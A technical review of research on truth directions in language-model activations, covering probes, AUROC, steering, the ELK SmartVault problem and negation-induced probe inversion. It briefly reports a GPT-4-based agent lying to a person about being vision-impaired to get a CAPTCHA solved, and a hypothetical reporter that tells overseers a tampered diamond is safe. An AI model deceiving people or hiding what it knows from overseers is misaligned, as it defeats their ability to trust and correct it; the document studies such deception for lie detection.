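# Truth directions in language models: what they encode and whether they can make models honest

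## What a truth direction is, and four things it might encode

A truth direction is a line in a large language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, along which true and false statements separate. Researchers have found truth directions in many models by feeding each model hundreds or thousands of sentences such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", recording the activations, and looking for a single direction that separates the true sentences from the false ones.

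Researchers are interested in these directions because language models produce false statements, and ignorance does not explain all of them. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) cites a GPT-4-based agent that got a person to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to be a vision-impaired human, after writing in its scratchpad that it should not reveal that it was a robot. If an overseer could tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true, they could catch such a lie without trusting the output, and might be able to edit the model so that it lied less. How reasonable those hopes are depends on what the direction encodes. It might track the facts, what the model takes to be the facts, what people commonly say, or the beliefs of the character whose words the model is producing. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose published parameters let outsiders record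 and change the activations.

### Activations and linear probes

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a long series of computations called layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then transforms each token's vector. The model uses the last token's vector in the final layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains this process with the prompt "New Orleans is in". A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability of coming next and "banana" a low one.

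An activation is the vector at one token and one layer, and in a large model it has thousands of entries. Information flows only forward through the text, so the activation at "New" cannot depend on later tokens. To tell whether a whole sentence is true, researchers therefore have to look near its end, usually at the final word or the full stop. The layer matters too. Marks and Tegmark found early layers uninformative. True and false statements separated abruptly in the early-middle layers, and somewhat deeper for complicated sentences such as conjunctions.

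A linear probe is a classifier that scores an activation h by a weighted sum of its entries:

s = w·h + b

Here w is a vector of weights, one for each entry of h, and b is a constant that sets the threshold. A positive score counts as "true" and a negative one as "false". When the training data are true and false statements, w is the truth direction.

Suppose activations had only two entries, a simplification Herrmann and Levinstein also use. Three true statements give (3, 1), (5, 2) and (4, 3), and three false ones give (0, 3), (2, 1) and (1, 2). The true statements average (4, 2) and the false ones (1, 2). Subtracting the second average from the first gives w = (3, 0), and putting the threshold halfway between them gives b = −7.5. The average true statement then scores 4.5 and the average false one −4.5. The second entry varies from statement to statement but is unrelated to truth, and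 the probe gives it a weight of 0.

This way of finding w is the difference of class means. The main alternative is logistic regression, which converts the score into a probability, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. With y = 1 for a true statement and y = 0 for a false one, the quantity to minimise is the average of −[y log σ(s) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(s))]. (Some methods do without labels and work from pairs of opposite statements.)

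The two procedures can return different directions from the same data. Marks and Tegmark explain that this can happen when the sentences also vary in a second feature, which the model encodes along a direction that is not at right angles to the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts w to cancel the interference from that feature. The tilt helps classify sentences, but w no longer points along the truth direction. The difference of means still does, as long as the second feature is independent of truth. The best direction for classifying sentences can therefore differ from the best estimate of the truth direction, which matters when someone wants to use w to change the model's activations as well as read from them.

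### Scoring a probe, and steering with it

The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the chance that it scores a random true item above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5. If three true statements score 6, 4 and 1, and two false ones score 3 and −2, there are six true-false pairs. The true statement scores higher in all of them except 1 against 3, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

On a new dataset, the probe might score the true statements −6, −4 and −1 and the false ones −3 and 2. Only one of the six true-false pairs would be in the right order, giving an AUROC of 0.17. The probe would be inverted, meaning that it still separates true from false fairly well but with the labels swapped. An AUROC near 0 means that the direction carries information about truth on the new data but points the wrong way, which is a different failure from carrying no information.

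AUROC depends only on how the scores are ordered. Adding 10 to every score in the first example leaves it at 0.83 but lowers accuracy at a threshold of zero from four in five to three in five, because every statement now counts as true. A high AUROC can also hide many errors at a strict threshold. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted one direction on Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and applied it unchanged inside 15 models to 200 statements not used in the fitting. AUROC ranged from 0.94 to 1.00, with a median of 0.96, but at a threshold that held false positives to 1%, the median probe caught only half of the actual positives.

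Steering uses the same direction to write instead of read. While the model runs, the experimenter replaces the activation h with

h + αw

and lets the later layers carry on from there. The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. In the two-entry example, α = 1 moves the average false statement from (1, 2) to (4, 2), exactly where the average true statement lies. Marks and Tegmark scale their directions by the same principle. If the model uses the direction, a false statement that has undergone the shift should get the treatment of a true one.

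Steering tests whether a direction affects a model's output. Probing alone cannot show this, because a probe may pick up a feature that is present in the activations but has no influence on the output. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, found this for a different concept, the utility of a situation. Of the directions they tried, the one from logistic regression classified best, but steering along it had little or no effect on the model's behaviour. Their honesty direction, which they extracted from the contrast between instructions to be honest and to be dishonest, did have an effect. Without intervention, the model named Mount Everest as the world's highest mountain. After they subtracted the direction, it placed that mountain in the United States.

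### Truthfulness and honesty

That last experiment is about honesty. The difference between honesty and truthfulness matters here, though many people use the words interchangeably. *Truthful AI* (2021) defines a truthful system as one that mostly succeeds in avoiding false statements, and an honest system as one that avoids asserting anything it does not believe. We check truthfulness by comparing the output with the world, and honesty by comparing it with the system's beliefs.

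A model can be honest and still say something false. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) trained models on synthetic documents built around invented claims, such as the claim that cakes normally bake at 450°F (the real figure is 350°F). If such training succeeds and the model answers "450°F" to a sincere question, it is being honest, because it says what it believes, but its answer is false. If a user then tells the same model to mislead a rival baker and it answers "350°F", the answer is dishonest even though it happens to be true, because the model believes it is false.

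*Truthful AI* recommends truthfulness rather than honesty as the standard for regulation, partly because truthfulness requires no account of what it would mean for a machine to believe something. It also warns that if a developer rewards a system for saying a falsehood and penalises it for dishonesty, the system can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood, which the paper calls "strategic delusion". Truthfulness also has a loophole, because under the definition used in *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a test of language models, a model that answers "No comment" to every question is perfectly truthful.

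Measuring a language model's honesty from its internals requires an account of what it means for the model to believe something. Herrmann and Levinstein offer a working definition: a model has beliefs if it internally tags sentences as true or false, perhaps with a degree of confidence, and uses those tags to work out what to output. They leave open whether any language model does this. They take the idea seriously because training a model to predict text does not determine how it makes its predictions, and keeping track of what is true would often help.

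### The four readings

The truth reading is the hypothesis that the direction encodes whether a claim is actually true. The relevant standard is that of Lin and colleagues, who count a claim as true only if it is literally true of the real world, so "Libras have friendly personalities" counts as false however many astrologers agree with it.

On the belief reading, the direction encodes what the model takes to be true. Its predictions differ from those of the truth reading only where the model is mistaken, as it is about the cake temperature after successful training. In that case, the belief reading predicts a high score for 450°F and the truth reading predicts a low one.

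According to the opinion reading, a truth direction encodes what people commonly say or believe. This possibility is hard to dismiss because language models learn from human text, which contains many shared errors. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes the "truth" that language models encode as consistency with the majority of examples in the training data. If the opinion reading is right, the direction would give a high score to the claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, a misconception that Lin and colleagues use as a test item.

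On the speaker reading, the truth direction encodes what the simulated character believes. The idea is that a model predicts a text better if it has a good guess about who wrote it. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) summarises the view that language models infer and simulate the agents behind a text, including their beliefs and goals, and the truth direction may be part of that simulation. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, give the example "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves." Physicists have given up the aether, but Charles Darwin would probably have endorsed the sentence. When a model plays Darwin in 1882, the sentence should therefore score high if the speaker reading is right and low if one of the others is.

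The table shows what each reading predicts if the direction encodes only that one thing. Each row specifies a setting, because the prediction for the same sentence can change with the model or speaker.

| Sentence and setting | Truth | Belief | Opinion | Speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The city of Paris is in France", in any ordinary text | high | high | high | high |
| "Cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis", put to a model that has learned otherwise and is speaking as a well-informed doctor | low | low | high | low |
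| "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", put to a modern model playing Darwin | low | low | low | high |
| "Cakes bake at 450°F", put to a model that has come to accept it and is playing a pastry chef who knows better | low | high | low | low |
| "The continents move", put to an imaginary model trained only on text from before 1900 and playing a geologist of the time | high | low | low | low |

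The last row shows a limit on the truth reading. A model's activations depend on its parameters and its prompt, and neither gives the imaginary model any information about continental drift. No direction can encode facts that have left no trace in the training data. A narrower version of the truth reading is defensible, in which the direction follows the facts where the model has the information to get them right, even if the model has also learned to say or accept the opposite.

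A fifth possibility is that the direction encodes how probable a text is. Sturgeon and colleagues concede that their probes may track coherence, or the likelihood of a statement appearing, instead of belief. Marks and Tegmark have fairly good evidence against the simplest version of this. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most likely country name is "France", which makes the sentence false. Across their negated city statements, the correlation between truth and text probability was −0.63 in the largest model they used. Probes they trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on some true/false datasets where truth and probability diverge. This evidence does not rule out the opinion reading, since people can hold an opinion without phrasing it in any particular sequence of words.

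### Why accuracy cannot choose between them

On ordinary test data, the four readings agree. For example, Paris is in France, a competent model has learned this, people say so, and almost anyone who writes about Paris believes it. A probe that tracked any one of the readings perfectly would get the same score.

Careful dataset design makes it harder to tell which of these a truth direction encodes. Marks and Tegmark used simple, uncontroversial statements whose truth value their models were very likely to understand, because errors on hard questions would have made the results harder to interpret. But this removes the cases where the truth differs from what the model believes or from people's opinions. They acknowledge that their results can't distinguish truth from closely related features such as "commonly believed" or "verifiable".

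Including a few statements on which popular opinion is wrong does not help much either. If opinion is wrong on 20 of the 1,000 statements in a test set, a probe that tracked opinion perfectly would still be 98% accurate against the facts, and most researchers would attribute the remaining 2% to noise.

The readings need not exclude one another, and a little algebra shows what happens if the model encodes several of these things at once. Give each statement four labels, each 1 or 0: t for whether it is true, m for whether the model believes it, o for whether people commonly hold it, and p for whether the speaker does. Suppose that the model adds a separate vector to the activation for each label that equals 1:

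h = h₀ + t·u_T + m·u_B + o·u_O + p·u_S + noise

If the four labels always agree in the training data, the difference of class means is

w = u_T + u_B + u_O + u_S

The procedure returns w, the sum of the four vectors, and more data of the same kind won't separate them. If the vectors are at right angles, u_B has length 3, u_S has length 1, and the other two are zero, then a plain true statement scores 10 higher than a plain false one. Accepting the cake claim raises the score by 9, and Darwin's endorsement of the aether raises it by 1. The probe's scores on plain statements, such as those about Paris and France, don't reveal this mix of belief and speaker. Steering along w would shift the model's activations along both u_B and u_S.

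To separate the readings, an experiment has to change one label and leave the others alone. Sturgeon and colleagues did this for the speaker. For each historical figure, they collected false claims the figure would have endorsed and matched them by topic with false claims the figure would have rejected. Every claim is false today, so a difference in scores cannot come from truth. Similarly, training a model on an invented fact changes the belief label, and using common misconceptions changes the opinion label. Researchers still complain that the training data of existing probes lacks such material. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) calls for data in which truth is decorrelated from the concepts that usually accompany it. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) argues that testing a lie detector requires models that verifiably believe the opposite of what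 they say.

### Where the question came from

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the best-known version of the worry that two very different mechanisms can look alike on every example anyone can check. The worry is older than most of the work on truth directions.

Their running example is an AI system called the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. One part of it, the predictor, takes the camera's view of the room and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People watch the predicted video and approve plans that appear to leave the diamond in place. But a plan might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would look just as good. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must in some way represent the tampering. The problem is how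 to extract this latent knowledge.

An obvious approach is to train a second component, the reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The training examples come from simple cases in which people are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce. The direct translator puts the predictor's internal information into human terms. If the predictor keeps a record of what is at each position in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is and reports it. The human simulator reports what a person would conclude from watching the video. In the simple cases people are right, so both reporters give identical answers and training does not select between them. If the people who label the examples make any mistakes, training favours the simulator, because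 it reproduces those mistakes. Under sophisticated tampering the two give different answers, and the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

Better labels do not remove the difficulty in the worst case. The report considers having a person stage the tampering, so that the label comes from someone who knows what happened. This rules out a reporter that simulates the naive observer, but not one that reasons as well as anyone could within human understanding, which still fails when the machine exploits physics that no human grasps. Giving the labellers AI assistance lets them label harder cases correctly, but the reporter could still fail in the same way on cases beyond their understanding. Because the report rejects any strategy for which ARC can construct a plausible failure, these arguments show what could happen and do not establish that training usually finds the simulator. In its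 announcement, ARC located the core difficulty in learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) applies the problem to language models as a search for patterns in a model's activations that robustly point to the truth even when the output is misleading. Here a probe acts as the reporter. A probe that works like the direct translator fits the belief reading, and one that works like the human simulator fits the opinion reading, or the speaker reading if the simulated human is a particular person.

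A linear probe seems to have an advantage over the reporter in the SmartVault because it only takes a weighted sum, which is far too simple to simulate a person. It can find a human's answer only if the model has already computed it. That might be reassuring for a vault controller, but a language model learned by predicting what people write, so an estimate of what a person would say is among the most useful things for it to compute. The question is easier to study here than in the vault because experimenters can often supply the hard cases themselves. They know where the aether theory went wrong and what temperature a cake needs, so they can write sentences on which the readings disagree and check which reading the probe's scores fit.

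## Statements about cities: finding a truth direction and moving statements along it

Before asking which of the four readings is right, researchers had to show that models have a truth direction. They had reason to doubt this, because some earlier probes failed on sentences containing the word "not". Marks and Tegmark used cleaner data and tested whether the model uses the direction. Many later studies reuse their statements and methods. The first version of their paper covers LLaMA-13B, an open-weight model from Meta with 13 billion parameters. The revised version covers its successor, LLaMA-2, in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion.

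### The statements

Marks and Tegmark generated most of their statements from templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]". They adapted the last three datasets in the table from other researchers' work to use as harder tests.

| Topic | Number of statements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Locations of cities | 1,496 | "The city of Baghdad is in China" (false) |
| Spanish-English translation | 354 | "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'" (false) |
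| Number comparisons | 1,980 with "larger", 1,980 with "smaller" | "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four" (true) |
| Two city statements joined together | 1,500 with "and", 1,500 with "or" | "It is the case both that … and that …" |
| Companies | 1,200 | "ArcelorMittal has headquarters in Luxembourg" (true) |
| Common claims | 4,450 | "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable" (true) |
| Assorted facts | 31,960 | "Olaus Rudbeck spoke the language Swedish" (true) |

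The city and translation statements also have negated versions, with "is not in" and "does not mean".

A probe can score well for the wrong reason if some other feature of the sentences correlates with truth. Many large cities are in China, so if Marks and Tegmark had picked the false countries from a list naming each country once, most statements ending in "China" would have been true. They instead picked the false countries in the same proportions as the true ones. In the "and" dataset, they made each of the two joined statements true with probability 1/√2 (about 0.71), independently of the other, so that half of the combined statements are true.

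### Where in the model to look

Even a ten-token statement produces hundreds of activations, one for each token at each layer. The revised paper uses patching to find out which of them affect the model's answer. The experimenter first runs the model on a true statement, followed by a request to label it TRUE or FALSE, and stores the activations. The second run uses a false statement that differs in one word. The third run uses the false statement again, but the experimenter replaces one activation with its counterpart from the true statement. If the answer moves towards TRUE, that activation carries information that affects the answer. The experimenter repeats the third run for every token and layer.

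Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, followed this procedure on newer models with pairs such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and "The city of Paris is in France". Patching had an effect at the city, the country, and the last token of the prompt. The effect at the city is unsurprising, since overwriting its activation more or less replaces Seattle with Paris. At the last token, the model is about to answer, so patching there may just replace the answer.

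The most interesting position to look for a truth direction is between these two, after the whole claim but before the request to label it. In the 7B and 13B versions of LLaMA-2, Marks and Tegmark found information about the whole statement in the activation at its closing punctuation. The 70B version showed this pattern for cities but not for translations, so a probe that uses only the activation at the full stop may miss some of this information in the largest model.

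At this position, truth accounts for much of the variation between statements. Activations in LLaMA-13B have 5,120 entries, but true and false statements separate when plotted along only the two directions in which a dataset varies most. After Marks and Tegmark removed the top few such directions, a linear probe could recover almost nothing about truth from the rest. This is partly because the statements follow templates, which leave little else to vary.

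### The probe and its covariance correction

Marks and Tegmark call their version of the difference of class means a mass-mean probe. If μ⁺ is the average activation of the true statements and μ⁻ that of the false ones, the direction and the probe are

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

p(h) = σ(θ·h)

where σ is the function that turns a score into a probability. There is no constant b, because they first subtract each dataset's overall average from its activations.

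For new statements of the same kind as the training data, they use a corrected version:

p(h) = σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹h)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of entries varies together within the true statements and within the false ones. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the weight of directions that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to truth. In the six-statement example from the previous section, θ was (3, 0). Each entry has a within-class variance of 4/6, and the covariance between the two is −1/6, so Σ⁻¹θ is (4.8, 1.2). The corrected probe gives some weight to the second entry, even though its average is the same for true and false statements, because it helps cancel noise in the first. This increases the distance between the class averages from 3.67 to 3.79 standard deviations.

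Marks and Tegmark prove that if both classes follow bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions with the same covariance, the corrected direction is the one logistic regression finds. But the correction is fitted to the noise in one dataset, and the noise may differ in another, so they use plain θ for other topics and for steering.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, give a further reason to expect plain θ to steer better. They study probes that predict a number by least squares, with a penalty λ on large weights. If we describe the activations by directions along which they vary independently of one another, the weight on each direction is

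weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples. Without the penalty, a direction in which activations hardly vary can get an enormous weight from a tiny chance covariance, whether or not the model uses it. Emneby and colleagues tested this on people's birth years in Llama-2-7B, by replacing one person's value along the probe's direction with another's. With the unpenalised probe, the error in the decade the model then gave was 13.7 (mean squared), the same as with no intervention. The best penalty brought it down to 7.1.

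As λ grows, the weights become proportional to the covariance alone. For a label that is 1 or 0, this covariance is q(1 − q)θ, where q is the share of true statements and θ is the difference of class means, so a heavily penalised probe points along θ. Steering in these experiments worked best at an intermediate penalty, however, so the argument doesn't show that θ is the best possible direction.

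### Transfer between topics

A probe trained only on statements about cities might detect the association between a city and its country rather than truth. To check for this, Marks and Tegmark tested probes on topics absent from their training data. In LLaMA-13B, probes trained only on number comparisons reached at least 95% accuracy on Spanish-English translations, regardless of the fitting method. It is hard to think of a superficial feature that "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four" shares with a correct translation of a Spanish word.

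The choice of method mattered more for probes trained on city statements and their negations. Across the test sets, these averaged 73% with logistic regression and 86% with the difference of means. Contrast-consistent search, which uses pairs of opposite statements instead of labels, averaged 84%. (Probes trained on cities without the negations did poorly on negated sentences.)

Du and colleagues found similar transfer in Llama-3.1-8B, a later model in the same family. They trained difference-of-means probes on five topics and tested them on a sixth. Accuracy ranged from 77% on assorted facts to 97% on classes of animals, and from 82% to 99% in the version of the model trained to follow instructions. The exact accuracies are less stable than the overall pattern. In *MURANO*, Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the original work on LLaMA-2-13B, and some of their probe accuracies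 differed from the published ones by up to 10.5 percentage points.

The original accuracies also depend on subtracting each dataset's average, which sets the threshold for each topic separately. This is easy with a balanced test set but not with a single sentence from a conversation. Marks and Tegmark say that many of their training sets did not determine the best threshold, and they leave the problem to future work. Their transfer results are evidence of a shared direction, but using it to detect lies would also require a way to set the threshold.

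### Likely and unlikely text

To check that their probes were not just detecting probable text, Marks and Tegmark built a control dataset of 10,000 texts with no factual claim to judge. LLaMA-13B generated the texts, each up to 100 tokens long and ending with either the model's most likely next token or its hundredth most likely. A probe trained on these texts learns to tell likely endings from unlikely ones.

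Such probes did clearly better than chance on city statements, where the true country is usually the probable one, but did poorly where probability doesn't indicate truth, as in number comparisons. For example, LLaMA-13B gives the false statement "Eighty-one is larger than eighty-two" a higher probability than the true statement "Eighty-one is larger than sixty-four". A probe for probable text gets this pair wrong, so probability cannot explain the truth probes' accuracy on comparisons.

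### Making the model call a false statement true

The steering test uses a prompt with five statements about what Spanish words mean in English, each followed by the correct label, TRUE or FALSE. The model then has to label a sixth statement, such as "The Spanish word 'uno' means 'floor'" (it means "one"). In the first version of the experiment, Marks and Tegmark changed only the layer-10 activations at the sixth statement's last word and closing punctuation. They added a multiple of the direction if the statement was false and subtracted it if the statement was true. None of the directions came from Spanish statements.

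The outcome is the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, which runs from −1 to 1. Without steering, LLaMA-13B averaged −0.45 on false statements and 0.55 on true ones.

| Source of the direction | Method | False statements after adding it | True statements after subtracting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | −0.45 | 0.55 |
| Cities | logistic regression | 0.23 | −0.01 |
| Cities | difference of means | 0.25 | −0.77 |
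| Cities and negations | logistic regression | 0.39 | −0.18 |
| Cities and negations | difference of means | 0.43 | −0.79 |
| Cities and negations | contrast-consistent search | 0.41 | −0.59 |
| Likely and unlikely text | logistic regression | wrong way | −0.01 |
| Likely and unlikely text | difference of means | 0.23 | −0.19 |

With the best direction, the model went from calling true statements TRUE with 77% probability to calling them FALSE with 89%. Training on negations as well as plain statements helped every time. The control, which uses likely and unlikely text, is less reassuring here than it was for probing. Marks and Tegmark call its effect small and inconsistent, but on false statements its difference of means worked almost as well as the one from cities (0.23 against 0.25). The gap between them was large only on true statements.

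These figures come from the most effective strength for each direction. Although α = 1 should be enough to move the average false statement to the average true one, the best direction needed α = 15 for false statements and α = 9 for true ones, which puts the activations far outside their normal range.

The revised paper reports a normalised indirect effect. Let D⁺ and D⁻ be the average probability differences for true and false statements without steering, and D* the average for false statements after steering. The effect is then

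(D* − D⁻) / (D⁺ − D⁻)

A value of 0 means that steering changed nothing, and 1 means that the model responds to the altered false statements just as it does to true ones. For the reverse test, D⁺ and D⁻ change places and D* is the average for the altered true statements. In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from cities and their negations scored 0.85 on false statements and 0.97 on true ones. Makou and colleagues got 0.88 and 0.98. By the same formula, the best LLaMA-13B results in the table are 0.88 and 1.34. The second is above 1 because the model's output leaned further towards "false" for the altered true statements than for ordinary false ones.

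Makou and colleagues added the difference of means, without extra scaling, in every layer from 8 to 14. Each layer passes on what it received along with its own output, so the seven additions accumulate. The total shift was probably again larger than the natural distance between true and false statements.

The effect also appears in newer models. Du and colleagues used a stricter measure, the fraction of the distance to complete certainty that steering covered, and found values of 0.61 to 0.83 across six topics in Llama-3.1-8B. The direction from this base model worked about as well in the instruction-following version as that version's own direction (0.90 against 0.88 on cities).

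### What the model uses

When LLaMA labels a statement, its later layers respond to some feature along this direction at the end of the statement. Statements about city locations and statements about Spanish vocabulary have this feature in common.

The direction does not act as a general push towards the word "TRUE". Marks and Tegmark tried the same shift at the ends of the other statements in the prompt and found no effect on the answer. They had also extracted the direction from plain statements, without asking the model to label them. Du and colleagues took theirs from the last token of a labelling prompt, where the model is about to answer, so their direction may partly encode the answer itself.

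In this test, however, the model judges finished sentences, and the same direction may matter less when the model chooses its own words. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, applied the shift one step earlier, for example after "The city of Riga is located in". They then checked whether the correct country gained more probability than a random alternative. Across 16 open-weight models, the difference-of-means direction had the weakest effect of the four they compared, at 0.155 on their scale. The strongest, at 0.439, came from a probe that uses every token of a sentence instead of only the last. Changing a model's verdicts is therefore different from changing what it writes, which matters for attempts to make models honest.

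The most general direction may not always be the most useful for steering. In an experiment in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), most domain-specific directions moved the model's output the intended way, but a direction common to all domains moved it slightly the other way.

### What simple statements cannot separate

These experiments don't favour any of the four readings over the others. If steering makes the model label "'uno' means 'floor'" as TRUE, the shift may have marked the sentence as true, as something the model believes, as something people commonly say, or as something the prompt's author would accept. That author has labelled five translations correctly, so all four readings lead to the same answer.

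Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot separate truth from common belief, and they do not try to separate it from what educated people believe. They also exclude answers to questions, insincere opinions, and false statements made on instruction. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), a follow-up that found consistent truth directions only in more capable models, likewise warns that such probes may not measure truth.

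Even after controlling for likely text, the direction may still encode opinion rather than truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* describes a small artificial model whose training data usually paired each subject with the same attribute and occasionally with a random one. The usual attribute counted as correct only because it was frequent. The model still developed a linear separation between true and false pairs, apparently by comparing the attribute it remembered with the one in the text. A large model that did the same would do well on city locations but go wrong on any subject about which most of its training text was wrong.

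Labeling statements only as true or false also fails to separate claims a model rejects from claims it knows nothing about. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested probes on statements about invented places, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and allowed the probes to abstain. The difference-of-means probe often confidently classified these statements as true or false. If it were detecting the model's beliefs, it should have abstained, because the model would have no beliefs about these places.

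Even some of the labels depend on people agreeing. For the common claims, people judged sentences written by GPT-3, an earlier language model, and Marks and Tegmark kept only those on which the judges agreed. The city data include at least one disputed claim, "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine." It is labeled true, but Russia has claimed the city since 2014, and a model playing a Russian official would probably deny it.

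## Negated statements: why truth probes invert and when they recover

Inserting "not" into a sentence reverses its truth value but leaves almost all of its words in place, so negation is a simple test of whether a probe detects truth or only something that correlates with truth in its training sentences. An early truth classifier failed this test badly. Later studies have explained much of the failure, which depends on the training sentences, the layer and the model.

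### The first classifier and its failure

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built the classifier in 2023. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes it as a small neural network that passes an activation through three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units and returns a number between 0 and 1. The hidden layers let it draw curved boundaries between true and false statements, so it is not a linear probe and has no single truth direction. Azaria and Mitchell tested it on two open-weight models from Meta, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, training a separate copy for each of five layers between the 16th and the 32nd, the last. Their statements covered six topics, such as animals, companies and chemical elements. They trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, so that the classifier could not succeed by learning the peculiarities of one topic. It was right most of the time, which suggested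 that the models had an internal record of what is true.

Nearly all of those statements were affirmative, meaning that they contained no "not". In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested negated statements too. Anyone who believes a claim should reject its negation, so a measure of belief should reflect that. They rebuilt the classifier for LLaMA-30B, an earlier model from Meta, and it did well on affirmative statements. They then wrote negated versions of the scientific facts and the company statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so labeling them all true would have been about 50% accurate. Five of the six classifiers they tested were less accurate than that.

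In a second attempt, the training data included the affirmative version of every test sentence. It also included negated statements from whichever of the two topics was not being tested (550 statements when the training topic was companies). The results were still poor. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the classifier had learned some feature that matches truth in the training data but not in slightly different sentences. They concluded much the same about an unsupervised probe.

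### A direction that flips

Marks and Tegmark got better transfer when they trained on both plain and negated city statements, but this left two possibilities open. The model might have one truth direction that affirmative sentences alone do not pin down, or it might have separate directions for affirmative and negated sentences. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed that there are two directions and that both kinds of sentence use both of them. They worked mainly with the instruction-following version of LLaMA3-8B and recorded the activation at the last token of each statement in layer 12, where true and false statements were furthest apart. Their model of that activation is

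h ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τp·t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the dataset, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, which points from false to true in both affirmative and negated statements. The vector t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

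Bürger and colleagues fitted both vectors to the activations by least squares, then tested each vector on a topic they had left out. The AUROC along t_G was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements, while along t_P it was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. t_G also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or" and on German translations, none of which were used in the fit. The same pair of directions appeared in models from the Gemma and Mistral families.

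The product τp is +1 exactly when the claim would be true without the "not". "Paris is not in France" is false (τ = −1) and negated (p = −1), so τp is +1, the same as for "Paris is in France". t_P therefore encodes whether Paris is in France, regardless of whether the sentence is negated.

An example with two-dimensional activations shows how a probe inverts. Let t_G = (1, 0), t_P = (0, 2) and μ = 0. "Paris is in France" then has the activation (1, 2) and "Paris is in Vietnam" has (−1, −2). The difference of class means for these affirmative statements is w = (2, 4), which scores them 10 and −10 and so classifies both correctly. But "Paris is not in Vietnam", which is true, has the activation (1, −2) and scores 2 − 8 = −6. "Paris is not in France", which is false, has (−1, 2) and scores 6, so the probe misclassifies both negated statements.

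The algebra is the same for any pair of vectors. A probe that uses the difference of means from affirmative statements has w = 2(t_G + t_P), and a true negated statement lies at t_G − t_P from its dataset's average. Its score is therefore

2(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = 2(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

On negated sentences, the probe inverts if t_P is longer than t_G, cannot tell true from false if the two are equally long, and works if t_G is longer. The angle between the vectors makes no difference.

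| Length of t_G | Length of t_P | Affirmative statements (true, false) | Negated statements (true, false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10, −10 | −6, 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4, −4 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 10, −10 | 6, −6 |

The scores in the table assume that the vectors are at right angles. The top and bottom rows have identical scores on affirmative statements, so testing on affirmative statements alone can't show which of the two probes will fail.

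If half of the training statements are negated, the contributions of t_P cancel and the difference of means is 2t_G. In the example this is (2, 0), which scores both true statements 2 and both false ones −2. This accounts for the better transfer that Marks and Tegmark found after adding negations. A small number of negations is not enough, however. If a fraction q of the training statements are negated, the difference of means is

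w = 2(t_G + (1 − 2q)·t_P)

Levinstein and Herrmann added 550 negated statements to more than 6,000 affirmative ones, so q was about 0.08. In the example, a q that small raises the score of a true negated statement only from −6 to −4.7. Their classifier was a neural network, which can in principle make better use of a few examples than a difference of means, but the calculation still makes their second result less surprising.

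### How the balance shifts between layers

Layer 12 is one of 32 layers in LLaMA3-8B. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) repeated the analysis at every layer of a closely related model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At each layer, they trained a logistic regression probe on 1,116 affirmative statements about cities and tested it on the negated versions.

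From layer 4 onwards, the probes separated true from false affirmative statements almost perfectly. In layers 4 to 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning they almost always scored false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way worked on both kinds of statement.

Poulis and colleagues then measured how much of the truth-related variance in the activations each of the two directions explains.

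| Layer | Share explained by t_P | Share explained by t_G |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.10 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |
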